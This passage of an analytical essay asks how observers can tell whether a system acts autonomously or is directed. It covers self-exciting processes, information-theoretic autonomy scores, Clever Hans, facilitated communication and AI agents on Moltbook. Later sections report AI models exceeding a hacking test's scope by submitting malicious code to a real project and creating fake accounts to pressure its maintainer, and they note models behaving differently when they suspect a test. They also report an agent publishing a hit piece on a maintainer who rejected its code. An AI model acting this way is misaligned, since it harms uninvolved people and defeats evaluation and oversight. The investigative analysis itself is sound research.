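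A method that ignores self-excitation will make the opposite mistake once n exceeds 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29, and report a changing outside rate even if that rate is constant. This threshold is closely related to the first. At an n of 0.29, self-excitation makes the variance of the counts in long windows twice their mean. Outside fluctuations with a scaled strength of 0.5 have the same effect when n is 0, so the variance alone cannot show which is responsible.

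Koyama and Shinomoto derived these thresholds for an outside rate that changes much more slowly than self-excitation acts. The method attributes everything to self-excitation when the outside rate changes about as fast as self-excitation acts, and it may attribute everything to outside causes when the rate changes faster. An observer who does not know how quickly events set off others can make similar mistakes. For example, the method may miss self-excitation altogether if the observer assumes too long a delay.

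Koyama and Shinomoto tested the method on Reddit, a discussion website. They collected 223,545 comments that mentioned the coronavirus in a world news forum between 19 January and 19 February 2020. They treated first comments on a post as responses to outside events and follow-up comments as internal. The method used only the times of the comments. In two separate weeks, its estimate of the outside rate closely matched the rate of first comments, and it estimated n at 0.84 and 0.81.

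They then predicted the total number of comments in one week from that week's rate of first comments and the previous week's value of n. The predictions were good, which suggests that n reflected something stable about how the forum worked. The forum suited the method, though, because comments typically set off others within about half an hour, while interest in a news story may last for many hours. The labels are also imperfect, because a follow-up comment may be a reaction to fresh news. Koyama and Shinomoto accept that dividing events into internal and external could be seen as a subjective interpretation without separate information about where the events came from.

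### Bursts that start and stop

The branching ratio can change too. Early in an epidemic, each case leads to more than one other, so n is above 1. It later falls below 1 as people change their behaviour or become immune. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) shows that a temporary episode of this kind can also make a system look permanently critical. In one set of simulations, n was 0.65 except during a short episode, when it rose to 1.35. Its average over the whole record was 0.79, but fitting a model with a constant n typically gave an estimate of 0.96. In 86% of the simulated records, a statistical test could not rule out an n of 1 or more.

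A burst of events might therefore mean that n rose for a while or that more events arrived from outside. Sornette compares these explanations using two models with the same number of adjustable quantities. In the internal model, n can differ before, during and after the burst while the background stays constant, and in the external model the background can vary in this way while n stays constant. Sornette estimates the start and end of the burst from the data, and also includes a model with no burst and one in which both n and the background change. The Bayesian information criterion then scores each model on its fit to the data, with a penalty for complexity.

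Testing external explanations alongside internal ones made false alarms rarer. Sornette simulated 200 records in which the background rose fivefold for a time but n stayed at 0.65. When the method allowed only for internal bursts, it wrongly found in 2.5% of the records that n had risen above 1. With all four models available, this fell to 0.5%. But the method then detected 71% of real internal bursts instead of 78%, and attributed 12.5% of real internal bursts to external causes.

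These figures assume that the observer knows how quickly events set off others. In a related test that considered only internal bursts, assuming a memory twice as long as the true one raised the false alarm rate from 4% to 34%. Estimating the memory from the data brought the rate back to 4%, but the method then detected fewer of the real bursts. Small rises in n are also hard to detect. An episode with an n of 1.05 needs about 2,000 events for an even chance of detection. Sornette concludes that if the background varies as quickly as events set off others, the observer needs information from outside the record to separate the two explanations.

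Health officials had such information in South Korea in 2015, during an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). They knew that a single traveller had brought in the virus, so every later case was internal to the country. They also had a separate estimate of the time between one person's symptoms and those of the people they infected. From the dates when 135 patients fell ill, Sornette estimated that the traveller had infected 27.5 people. Contact tracing, in which investigators interview patients and follow up their contacts, had found 26. The estimated average was 3.9 infections per patient for those who fell ill between 17 and 27 May, and 0.05 for those who fell ill later. The second figure is probably too low, since contact tracing documented at least twice as many infections from the later group, but even the traced infections came to far fewer than one per patient. A model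 with a constant n gave 1.77, which would mean that the outbreak had been growing throughout.

The MERS analysis worked well because investigators had already determined which cases came from outside. An observer who can intervene could instead add events, pressing the box's lever by hand at random times and counting the presses that follow. If n is 0.6 and the box reacts to these presses as it does to its own, each one should lead to 1.5 extra presses on average. Because the observer chose the times at random, a changing background could produce that result only by chance.

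## What do numerical measures of autonomy measure?

Most numerical measures of autonomy use recordings of a system and its surroundings to score how much the system's own past helps to predict its next action, once the surroundings are taken into account. A high score does not show that the system's past caused the action, because one thing can predict another without causing it.

### How much the past adds

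Information theory measures uncertainty, or entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy and a certain outcome has none. In general, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible state. Conditional mutual information is the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z:

I(X : Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

Suppose the box's arm is either up or down, and a coin toss decides each minute whether the lamp is on. If the lamp is off, the arm stays where it is. If the lamp is on, a random device inside the box picks the next position. Someone who knows only whether the lamp is on has one bit of uncertainty about the next position. Learning the current position removes all of this uncertainty when the lamp is off and none of it when the lamp is on. The lamp is off half the time, so the conditional mutual information is 0.5 bits.

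Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed this quantity as a tentative measure of autonomy:

Aₘ = I(next state : current state | environment now and in the previous m steps)

Albantakis (2021) explains in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* that the measure is based on two requirements: the environment should not control the system, and the system should determine its own states. Each requirement corresponds to one term of the formula. If the environment fully determines the next state, H(X | Z) is zero and so is the score. If the system's states are all random, H(X | Z) is high, but knowing the current state does not reduce it, so the score is again zero.

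The number of bits also depends on how many states the system has. If nothing in the recorded environment indicates the time, a clock with 12 positions scores 3.6 bits and one with 60 positions scores 5.9, although the two are equally independent of their surroundings.

Bertschinger and colleagues found that this measure works well if the system cannot influence its environment. If the system has full control of its environment, the environment's history becomes a record of what the system did. Someone who already knows that history learns little from the system's own past, so the score falls even though the system is in charge. For such cases they recommend leaving the environment out:

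A* = I(next state : current state)

To choose between the two formulas, an observer has to know whether the system controls the environment or vice versa, which is often what the observer is trying to find out.

### A version that uses regression

Anil Seth's G-autonomy makes a similar comparison with simpler statistics. It adapts Granger causality, a method from economics in which one series of measurements "causes" another if it helps to predict it. In *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), Seth asks instead whether a series helps to predict itself. The observer fits two linear regressions to a system variable x, using past values of the environment z:

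- Without the system's past: x(t) = Σ bᵢ z(t − i) + error₁
- With the system's past: x(t) = Σ aᵢ x(t − i) + Σ cᵢ z(t − i) + error₂

G-autonomy = ln(variance of error₁ / variance of error₂)

For example, suppose that each minute a box's temperature keeps 60% of its previous departure from the average, and random changes inside the box add a variance of 1. If the surroundings have no effect, the prediction errors have a variance of 1.56 without the box's past and 1 with it. G-autonomy is ln 1.56, or about 0.45. The box gets this score simply because its temperature changes slowly.

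Seth tested the measure on a simulation of predators and prey and reported that evolutionary adaptation increased autonomy. This fits the idea that adapted animals rely more on their own states. But smoother movement would also make an animal's past a better guide to its future, so the score alone does not show what evolution changed.

G-autonomy and the information measure agree up to a constant factor if all the variables together follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution and both methods use the same past values. Barnett, Barrett and Seth proved the matching result for influence between two series in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) give the conversion factor of 2 in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*. The same algebra applies to G-autonomy because the entropy of a normal variable is half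 the logarithm of its variance, plus a constant. The box's 0.45 therefore corresponds to 0.22 in natural-logarithm units, or 0.32 bits.

The two measures can give opposite results for other systems. One example is the box that presses on every second flash, if the lamp flashes in a random half of all minutes. Each flash switches the box's counter between 0 and 1, and without a flash the counter stays the same. The flash and the current count together determine the next count, so A₀, the information measure with m set to 0, is one bit. But neither is correlated with the next count on its own, so the regressions predict nothing and G-autonomy is zero.

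### The puppet

A puppet has two poses and copies a hidden signal, which flips with probability 0.1 at each step. An observer who does not know about the signal has one bit of uncertainty about the puppet's next pose. Learning the current pose reduces this to 0.47 bits, because the puppet holds its pose 90% of the time. The observer therefore gives the puppet an autonomy score of 0.53 bits, although the signal determines every pose.

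If the observer records the signal, the score falls to zero, because the signal already reveals the current pose and learning the pose adds no information. An inaccurate recording only partly corrects the score. If the observer misreads the signal one time in ten and uses only the latest reading, the puppet still scores 0.21 bits.

A slower puppeteer also makes the puppet seem more autonomous. If the signal flips with probability 0.01, an observer who doesn't see the signal will score the puppet at 0.92 bits. The extra 0.39 bits come from the signal changing less often, because the puppet still copies it in the same way.

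Statistical corrections for hidden influences are unlikely to help. Barrett and colleagues describe one, partial Granger causality, which uses patterns that a hidden factor leaves in the other recorded variables. They note that it works only if the factor affects all of those variables roughly equally. But a puppeteer's signal may affect only the puppet.

### The notebook

The opposite error occurs when a system stores its memory outside itself. Suppose a person with severe memory loss works on one of two jobs each day and records which one in a notebook. The next morning, the person reads the entry and continues with the same job 90% of the time. The person scores 0.53 bits if an observer ignores the notebook, but zero if the observer treats it as part of the environment, because the entry reveals what the person did yesterday.

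The person would also score zero if they had a perfect memory and never needed to read the notebook, because the notebook would still duplicate what they remembered. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that A₀ decays as an agent gains control of its environment.

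If the observer records the person and the notebook once per day, and the puppet and its signal once per step, the two records have identical statistics, each with two matching columns that change together 10% of the time. No calculation on those columns can show that the signal controls the puppet while the person controls the notebook. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that this ambiguity arises when a system and its environment influence each other.

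Columns can also match when neither system influences the other. For example, a clock scores zero if the observer records a second clock that shows the same time.

| System | Outside variable | Score if the observer misses it | Score if the observer records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppet | Hidden signal | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Person | Notebook | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| 12-position clock | Second clock | 3.6 bits | 0 |
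| Counter in the box | Lamp flashes | 0 | 1 bit |

The counter's score rises when the observer records the flashes, because the count then follows a rule instead of seeming to change at random. So an observer cannot treat a score as an upper limit that better records would only reduce.

It is unclear whether the counter's one bit should be considered autonomy. Ingel and colleagues use partial information decomposition to divide A₀ into "unique" information, which comes from the system alone, and "synergistic" information, which requires both the system and the environment. The counter's bit is entirely synergistic because the count and the flash determine the result only in combination, like the fox's hunger and the food in the bowl. Ingel and colleagues suspect that unique information is the better measure of autonomy, which would give the counter zero, but they leave the question open.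 Researchers also disagree about how to calculate the division.

### Does remembering the environment count?

Bertschinger's 2009 summary of the work reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory. This is a problem if what the system remembers came from outside. The box's counter, for example, would score zero if the observer knew the starting count and had recorded every flash since.

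Albantakis found a similar case in simulated agents with small networks that had evolved to follow a winding path. In one version of the task, each turn symbol always had the same meaning. In two others, the meanings changed between trials, so an agent could benefit from learning and remembering them. Albantakis analysed the 97 agents that completed every path, using the last four steps of their sensor inputs as the environment's history. The score was close to zero when the meanings were fixed and about one bit when they changed. That bit probably came from the agent's memory of what the symbols meant, and Albantakis suggests that it might disappear if the history covered more steps.

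With a long enough history, the measure may pick up only random noise within the system. Albantakis therefore argues against discounting memory altogether, because memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings. This seems right for an observer who wants to know what controls an action now. A person who follows yesterday's instructions in an empty room is not responding to anything in the room. But the choice of history length, m, then becomes part of what the observer means by autonomy, so a score is incomplete without the value of m.

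### Influence in each direction

Another approach measures influence in each direction separately. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent's plasticity as how much its observations influence its actions, and its empowerment as how much its actions influence its later observations. Their basic tool is directed information, which respects the order of events:

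information from X to Y = Σ I(X up to step i : Yᵢ | Y before step i)

This measure can distinguish the puppet from the person if the observer knows which column changes first. Each new value of the signal contains 0.47 bits that can't be predicted from earlier values, and the puppet then copies that value. So 0.47 bits per step flow from the signal to the puppet, and none flow back. The person chooses before the entry appears in the notebook, so the same amount flows from the person to the notebook. But this order doesn't prove influence, because a hidden switch could turn on a lamp and then move the puppet.

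The person's plasticity is zero in this calculation, even though they consult the notebook every morning. Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity is always zero in a deterministic environment, where an agent's past actions fix what it observes next. A notebook that always contains what the person wrote is such an environment. Their past choices have already determined what each entry says, so reading it gives them nothing new to react to.

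Abel and colleagues' full definition avoids this by taking the highest value over a set of possible environments, which they suggest defining through interventions. If the set includes notebooks in which someone else has changed the entries, the person's plasticity is above zero. Empowerment is likewise the highest value over the ways an agent could act. Both are therefore capacities, and the values calculated from a record of one environment may be much lower.

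Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's plasticity and empowerment limit each other over any given stretch of time. With two possible actions and two possible observations, their sum cannot exceed about one bit per step. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end of the row, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from the light. In the rooms between, the mouse has some plasticity and some empowerment.

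Plasticity is close to responsiveness, and empowerment is influence over the surroundings. Neither is autonomy in the sense of dependence on a system's own states. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some of both. A thermostat would then count as an agent, since the room's temperature affects its switching and its switching affects the room's temperature.

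### Distance from human behaviour

All these measures need a record of the system's surroundings or inputs. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) proposes a score for machines that an observer meets "in the wild", without knowing their goals or design. The observer would compare a machine's actions with a table of recorded human actions. The score is the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. For example, if a human driver slows down, turns left, speeds up and turns right, and a vehicle does the same without speeding up, the distance is 1. Pittman treats a greater distance as a sign of more autonomy and converts the distance to a five-level scale used for self-driving cars.

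Pittman offers this as a theoretical framework and presents no data. The proposal also measures the wrong thing, because a machine's resemblance to a human driver is weak evidence of what controls it. A car that a person steers remotely along a strange route could get a high score, and a self-driving car that had learned to imitate people would get a low one. Pittman treats the score as a minimum level of autonomy, so the low score would not count against the self-driving car, but the remote-controlled car's high score would still be wrong.

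The scoring has practical problems too. Longer recordings allow larger distances, and Pittman does not explain how to fit those distances to a scale that ends at 5.9. The procedure also ignores any action missing from the human table, although an action no human had performed would be the clearest departure from human behaviour.

Pittman is right that many autonomy scores require information an outside observer lacks, but goes too far in claiming that all existing methods depend on details such as goals and mission parameters. An observer can calculate G-autonomy from any recorded series for the system and its environment, including series of outward movements.

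### Internal states and interventions

The information measure is harder to use from outside because its formula refers to the system's state. An observer can substitute outward actions for the state, but the score may change. The counter in the box scores one bit. If the observer scores the presses instead, and already knows the flashes in the current and previous minutes, knowing whether the box pressed in the previous minute adds only 0.25 bits. The complete record of earlier presses raises this to 0.5 bits, which is the maximum because half of all minutes have no flash and therefore no press to predict.

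Even a researcher with full access to an agent has to decide what counts as its state. Ingel and colleagues trained one agent to collect food on a grid. They first used the agent's location as its state, but the results were hard to interpret, so they switched to the corners it was heading for. An outside observer could see the agent's location but would have to infer its destination.

In a second experiment, Ingel and colleagues trained agents to reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols (2, 1, 1) that was sometimes hidden. As the pattern was hidden more often, A₀ fell in bits but rose as a share of all the information about the agent's next state. The rising share fits the expectation that agents relied more on memory when they had less to observe. The estimates were rough because each came from only 600 time steps, while the 15 bins for memory values and six environmental states allowed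 1,350 combinations of current memory, next memory and environment. Small samples tend to make such scores too high, because chance patterns look like information. Regression needs less data but misses relationships like the counter's.

Interventions can distinguish systems that look the same in a passive record. An observer could turn the puppet to a random pose and let go. The puppet's next pose would follow the signal, so the imposed pose would provide no information about the next one. The observer could also give the person a randomly chosen job for one day. The person would write it down and continue with it the next day 90% of the time, so the imposed job would provide 0.53 bits of information about the next day's job.

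If the observer also replaced the notebook entry at random each night, the person would follow the false entry, and the imposed job would no longer make any difference. This would show that the person's day-to-day consistency depends on the notebook, but not whether the notebook belongs inside the boundary. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook used in this way can be part of a person's mind. On that view, replacing an entry is more like altering a memory than changing the surroundings.

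Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of their measure that resolves the ambiguity about whether the system controls the environment or the environment controls the system, provided the observer knows how the two interact. Calculating it in full generally requires knowing how the system responds from every possible state, which an outside observer rarely does.

Simple interventions need much less access. After training, Ingel and colleagues replaced the pattern 2, 1, 1 with 2, 2, 2. Most agents copied the new pattern while it was visible and reproduced the old one while it was hidden. The researchers did not find this result interesting, because it had no clear relation to their information scores. But an observer who knew the training pattern and could not look inside the program would learn from it that the visible symbols controlled the agents' actions when they were available,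 and that something the agents had stored controlled those actions when they were not.

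## How can an observer tell whether a person is secretly directing a system?

Turning the puppet by hand showed that something else was choosing its poses, but not what it was. An observer who suspects a person can often test this more directly by controlling what that person knows, because people can only direct a system using what they know.

### Giving the suspect different information

Suppose a box presses its lever when a lamp is on, and the observer suspects that a man across the room is working the box's arm by remote control. While the man and the box can both see the lamp, either could be making the presses match it. The observer therefore puts the man behind a screen with his own lamp and, every minute, tosses a separate coin for each lamp to decide whether it is on.

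Over 200 minutes, the two lamps will match about half the time, and those minutes don't help to separate the explanations. In the other 100 minutes, only one lamp is on. If the box presses in 46 of the 50 minutes when only the man's lamp is on, and in 3 of the 50 when only its own lamp is on, the man is directing it. The test works whether he uses a radio, a thread or a magnet, and even if he doesn't realise he is directing the box.

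One test is to give the man information that differs from the box's. If he controls the box, it should make particular wrong presses that a faulty box would be unlikely to make by accident. Leaving him without a lamp would be simpler, but if the box then stopped responding to its own lamp, the cause could be some other problem, such as a screen that blocks its light.

The test covers only the suspects the observer has thought of. If a woman by the window has a second remote control and can see the box's lamp, the presses will follow that lamp, and the observer will wrongly conclude that the box is working alone. The best protection is to use information that the system has and nobody in the room does.

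### The horse that did arithmetic

Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, believed he had taught his horse Hans to read and do arithmetic. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and was correct even when strangers asked them. In 1904 a commission of 13 people, including a vet and a circus owner, watched for signals and found no trick.

In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described showing the horse Hans cards with printed numbers and varying whether the questioner knew the number. Hans tapped the correct number 98% of the time when the questioner knew it and 8% of the time when the questioner did not.

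To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans heard both. Hans gave the right total in 3 of 31 trials, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioner knew the total. By the lower bound on the probability of necessity, at least 26 of those 29 correct answers depended on someone else knowing the total. Pfungst ran each informed trial straight after an uninformed one, so Hans may have benefited a little from a second attempt. Randomising the order would have ruled this out, but a second attempt is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

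These trials showed that Hans needed a person who knew the answer, but they did not show how the answer reached him. To find out, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst then watched the questioners closely. They leaned forward slightly after asking a question, which started the tapping, and raised their heads slightly when Hans reached the right number, which stopped it. When Pfungst made these movements on purpose, he could start and stop the tapping without asking anything.

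The commission had looked for a deliberate trick, but von Osten and the other questioners were directing the horse without knowing it. Pfungst later took the horse's place in a laboratory and tapped out numbers that other people were thinking of. He found that 23 of the 25 people gave him the same kind of involuntary signal. When the direction could be unconscious, a suspect's sincere denial is therefore weak evidence against it.

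### Who is typing?

Facilitated communication is a technique for people who cannot speak. A helper, called a facilitator, supports the person's hand or arm while the person types or points to letters. In the early 1990s, people with severe autism who had never used language seemed to be writing fluent sentences this way. As with Hans, the typist and the facilitator usually knew the same things, so an observer could not tell from the content of a message which of them it came from.

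In *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) tested 12 typists who lived at a centre for people with autism, together with nine facilitators. The typists had to name pictures of everyday objects. In some trials the facilitator could not see the picture, and in others the typist worked without help. In a third set, the typist and the facilitator each saw a picture hidden from the other, and the two pictures were sometimes the same and sometimes different.

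With a facilitator's help, the typists scored zero whenever the facilitator had not seen the same picture. When the typist and facilitator saw different pictures, the only pictures named correctly were the facilitator's.

Defenders of the technique objected that formal tests make typists anxious and that some typists have trouble finding words. This might explain the failures when the facilitator saw nothing, but it doesn't explain the trials with two pictures. Anxiety could stop a person who has seen a key from typing "key", but it would not lead them to type "cup" when only the facilitator had seen a cup. The typists were also under the same pressure when both people saw the same picture, and some of those answers were right.

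The facilitators appear to have been as sincere as von Osten, and many were distressed by the results. The test shows who produced the names of the pictures but not how much the typists understood, because a person whose hand someone else controls can't demonstrate their understanding.

### Posting on a schedule

In late January 2026, a discussion website called Moltbook opened for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions. Within days, its agents seemed to have founded a religion, debated their own consciousness and declared hostility to humanity. Li (2026) argued in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people were responsible for most of this. Security researchers had already found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that a person could post under any agent's name.

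Li could not control what the agents or their owners knew, so he looked at timing. The agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes each agent on a regular "heartbeat". On Moltbook, the heartbeats are at least four hours apart. At each one, the agent reads the site, decides whether to post or comment, and goes back to sleep. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself would post at regular intervals, while a person could prompt it at any time and break the pattern.

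He calculated each account's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between its posts divided by the mean interval. He included only accounts with at least five posts, which left 9,838 of the 55,932.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

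These thresholds are hard to defend. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, with no human involvement. The number of wake-ups from one post to the next has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p, so the coefficient of variation is √(1 − p). This is below 0.5 only if p is above 0.75. An agent that posts at half of its wake-ups scores 0.71 and falls in the unclear group, even though no human is directing it.

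An agent can also exceed the upper threshold without any help. If it publishes three posts a minute apart at every four-hour heartbeat, its intervals repeat as 1, 1 and 238 minutes. This cycle is perfectly regular, but its coefficient of variation is about 1.4.

A bigger problem comes from Moltbook's shutdown after a security breach, which lasted 44 hours by Li's count. His stated procedure removes intervals shorter than one second but not the gap left by the shutdown. An agent with 30 intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has a coefficient of variation of about 1.3. Within Li's fourteen days of data, any agent that made at least five posts, posted exactly every four hours and was active before and after the shutdown would score above 1 and count as human-influenced.

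The method can also make the opposite mistake and classify a person's posts as autonomous. A person who posts at completely random times has a long-run coefficient of 1, which is the upper threshold. With five posts, such a person would score below 0.5 and count as autonomous between 13% and 20% of the time, depending on which common formula for the standard deviation the analyst uses.

### Checking the classification

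Nobody knew which posts people had prompted, so Li tested whether timing was associated with other signs that should accompany human involvement. One was content, such as promotional language or phrases suggesting that an agent had completed an assigned task. Another was ownership, for instance whether the account that owned the agent had any followers. Neither was significantly associated with timing (P = 0.20 for content and 0.42 for ownership), and the strength of both associations was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

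Li concludes that the three signs capture different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, but one would also expect this result if irregular timing had little to do with human involvement. He reports elsewhere that posts from irregular accounts were concentrated in groups of spam and promotion. One group consisted of 118 posts with identical text, which looks more like the work of a script than of a person typing each post.

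Li therefore relies mainly on the shutdown. The site reset every agent's login before it restarted, so a person had to reconnect each one. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But he also writes that scheduled agents "resumed posting before human operators re-engaged", citing a rise in the autonomous share from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after the restart. The shutdown did not test the method if either order would have been taken as confirming it.

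The 87.7% figure may also be partly an artefact. Accounts that posted before the shutdown and soon after it have a long gap in their records whoever was running them, and the gap makes their timing look irregular. The shutdown dates are also uncertain, because the start and end times Li gives are about 68 hours apart, not 44, and he counts comments made on 2 February, when the site should have been offline according to those times.

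Li also traced six topics that had attracted wide attention, including the religion and the claims of consciousness. Three began with accounts that had irregular timing, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. He attributed a fourth, hostility to humans, to human influence because it became 7.22 times less common after the restart. However, the phrase "my human" also became 3.93 times less common, and Li attributes that phrase to a suggestion in the site's instructions to agents. So a steep decline after the restart isn't enough to show that people were promoting a topic by hand.

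Li's evidence about coordination is more convincing. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected in the first part of the study, almost all of them on one day. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents with separate schedules would be very unlikely to maintain such short gaps across 877 posts. The four accounts probably shared a script or an operator, although Li found that their comments varied more than those of typical accounts, which is some evidence against a single author.

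### What a regular schedule leaves out

Even a flawless measure of regularity would show only that an account ran on a schedule. A person can write a message and set a timer to post it every four hours. Timing also cannot reveal instructions that an owner gave before the first post. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) points out that people write the files that set a Moltbook agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules. An owner who writes "you believe that machines should rule" into such a file, then leaves the agent alone for a month, strongly influences what it says without affecting when it posts.

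Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes applies here too. The heartbeat triggers the post, and the owner's file is part of why it triggers that post and not another. Whether the owner is "directing" the agent depends on which kind of cause the observer is asking about, so an estimate of the share of autonomous agents means little until someone specifies the kind.

Moltbook's managers could have tested for live direction with the method Wheeler and colleagues used. They could have added one invented detail to the copy of a discussion that an agent received, and a different one to the web page that its owner might read. A reply that mentioned the owner's detail would be strong evidence that a person had supplied the content. A reply that mentioned the agent's detail would show that the agent's own reading had shaped the reply, though the owner might still have told it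 to join that discussion.

### Running the agent again

An investigator can come close to returning a software agent to the moment before an action, which is impossible with a horse or a patient. The next action of an agent based on a language model depends on the model, the text it has received so far and usually some random draws. An investigator who has the model and the saved text can load them, change one item and let the agent continue, and can repeat this as many times as needed.

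An agent may act differently in a replay even if the investigator changes nothing, because of the random draws, so the investigator also needs a set of unaltered replays as a baseline. Every replay starts from the same point, so fatigue, mood and earlier events cannot explain a difference between the altered and unaltered replays. The investigator could also test for a hidden operator by replaying the record with nobody at the keyboard. If the action keeps recurring, it did not need a live instruction. If it never recurs, something is missing from the record, perhaps a person's message or a web page that has since changed.

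Investigators used replays after an incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI was testing the hacking skills of AI models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5, by having them retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, ran without its usual safeguards against hacking, and went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

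The testers had set the task but had not asked for this attack. During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", which suggested that it attacked them because it took them for part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about the maintainer affected the attack.

The researchers started each replay at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They had the model summarise the run so far, as agents routinely do when the full record gets too long. They then added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. In one set of replays, Mythos 5 continued its task for up to 50 turns while a simulator produced every response from the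 outside world. In another, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

When given about four of the 16 pieces of added information, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even when given all 16, it still attacked in every replay.

This resembles the test with two lamps. The information about the maintainer gave the model a reason to stop, the assigned task gave it a reason to continue, and it kept attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues think a drive to complete tasks probably caused the behaviour, but they describe their evidence as indirect. A useful further test would be to change the task and keep the information about the maintainer the same. If the attacks stopped when the model was told in the summary that it had already retrieved the protected data, that would be much better evidence that the task was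 responsible.

A direct instruction reduced the attacks. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 other changes, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but even 31% is far below the rate without the instruction. So the model responded to the summary's contents, but not to most of the facts that should have mattered.

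### What a replay can miss

The results do not show that the attack was independent of whether Mythos 5 represented the maintainer as real. The experiment changed the evidence the model received, but not necessarily what it concluded from that evidence. In some replays, its reasoning still described the maintainer as simulated despite the added statements.

Observers can also use replays to compare systems. Järviniemi and colleagues gave the edited summaries to other models, and most of them also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never attacked. The starting text was the same, so the difference must come from the models. But it may not come from a greater reluctance to cause harm, because Opus 5.5's reasoning more often mentioned that the exercise might be a test of its conduct.

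The same problem affected a larger experiment with 100 invented scenarios, in which a model could attack someone unconnected with its task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described its tool results as fabricated, so its behaviour in the simulation may be a poor guide to what it would do on the real internet. Mythos 5's results are easier to interpret because it mentioned a possible test of its conduct in only 2% of runs.

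An investigator who replays an event has to decide which parts of the original to keep. This replay used a summary instead of the full history and a simulator instead of the internet. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that an agent would normally receive limits on its task from its user or developer, not from a summary of its own work. An instruction from either of them might have stopped all of the attacks.

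The investigators needed the model, the saved record and a way to run them safely. Someone who only sees an agent's posts on a website has none of these.

### The agent and the chart library

A dispute in February 2026 shows the practical effect of lacking such access. Willison (2026) reports in *12th February 2026* that it began when an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small improvement to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the proposal, and the account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

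Shambaugh wrote in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that an AI agent whose owner was unknown had written and published the attack autonomously. Willison also thought the account was running on OpenClaw, the software behind the Moltbook agents, and called it autonomous enough to respond to the rejection this way. But 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* referred to an "alleged AI agent" and noted how much human activity on Moltbook had passed for the work of AI. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt.

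The reader was right about the evidence available then. Nearly everyone agreed that the rejection triggered the post, but the agent might have reacted on its own, or its operator might have read the rejection and told the agent to retaliate. Both could read the same public page, so the content of the post could not show which had happened, just as a correct answer from Hans could not show who had done the sum.

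The operator came forward anonymously mid-month. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. He had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched it between several AI models. He said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication. The Decoder reports that he apologised to Shambaugh.

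The operator's denial differs from von Osten's because a person can move their head without noticing but can hardly type an order to an agent without noticing. The main risk is therefore that the operator was lying rather than mistaken. He had an obvious reason to deny responsibility, but he was anonymous and could have stayed silent, and writing a post in response to a rejection is well within what such an agent can do. His account is plausible, but it comes from the person under suspicion.

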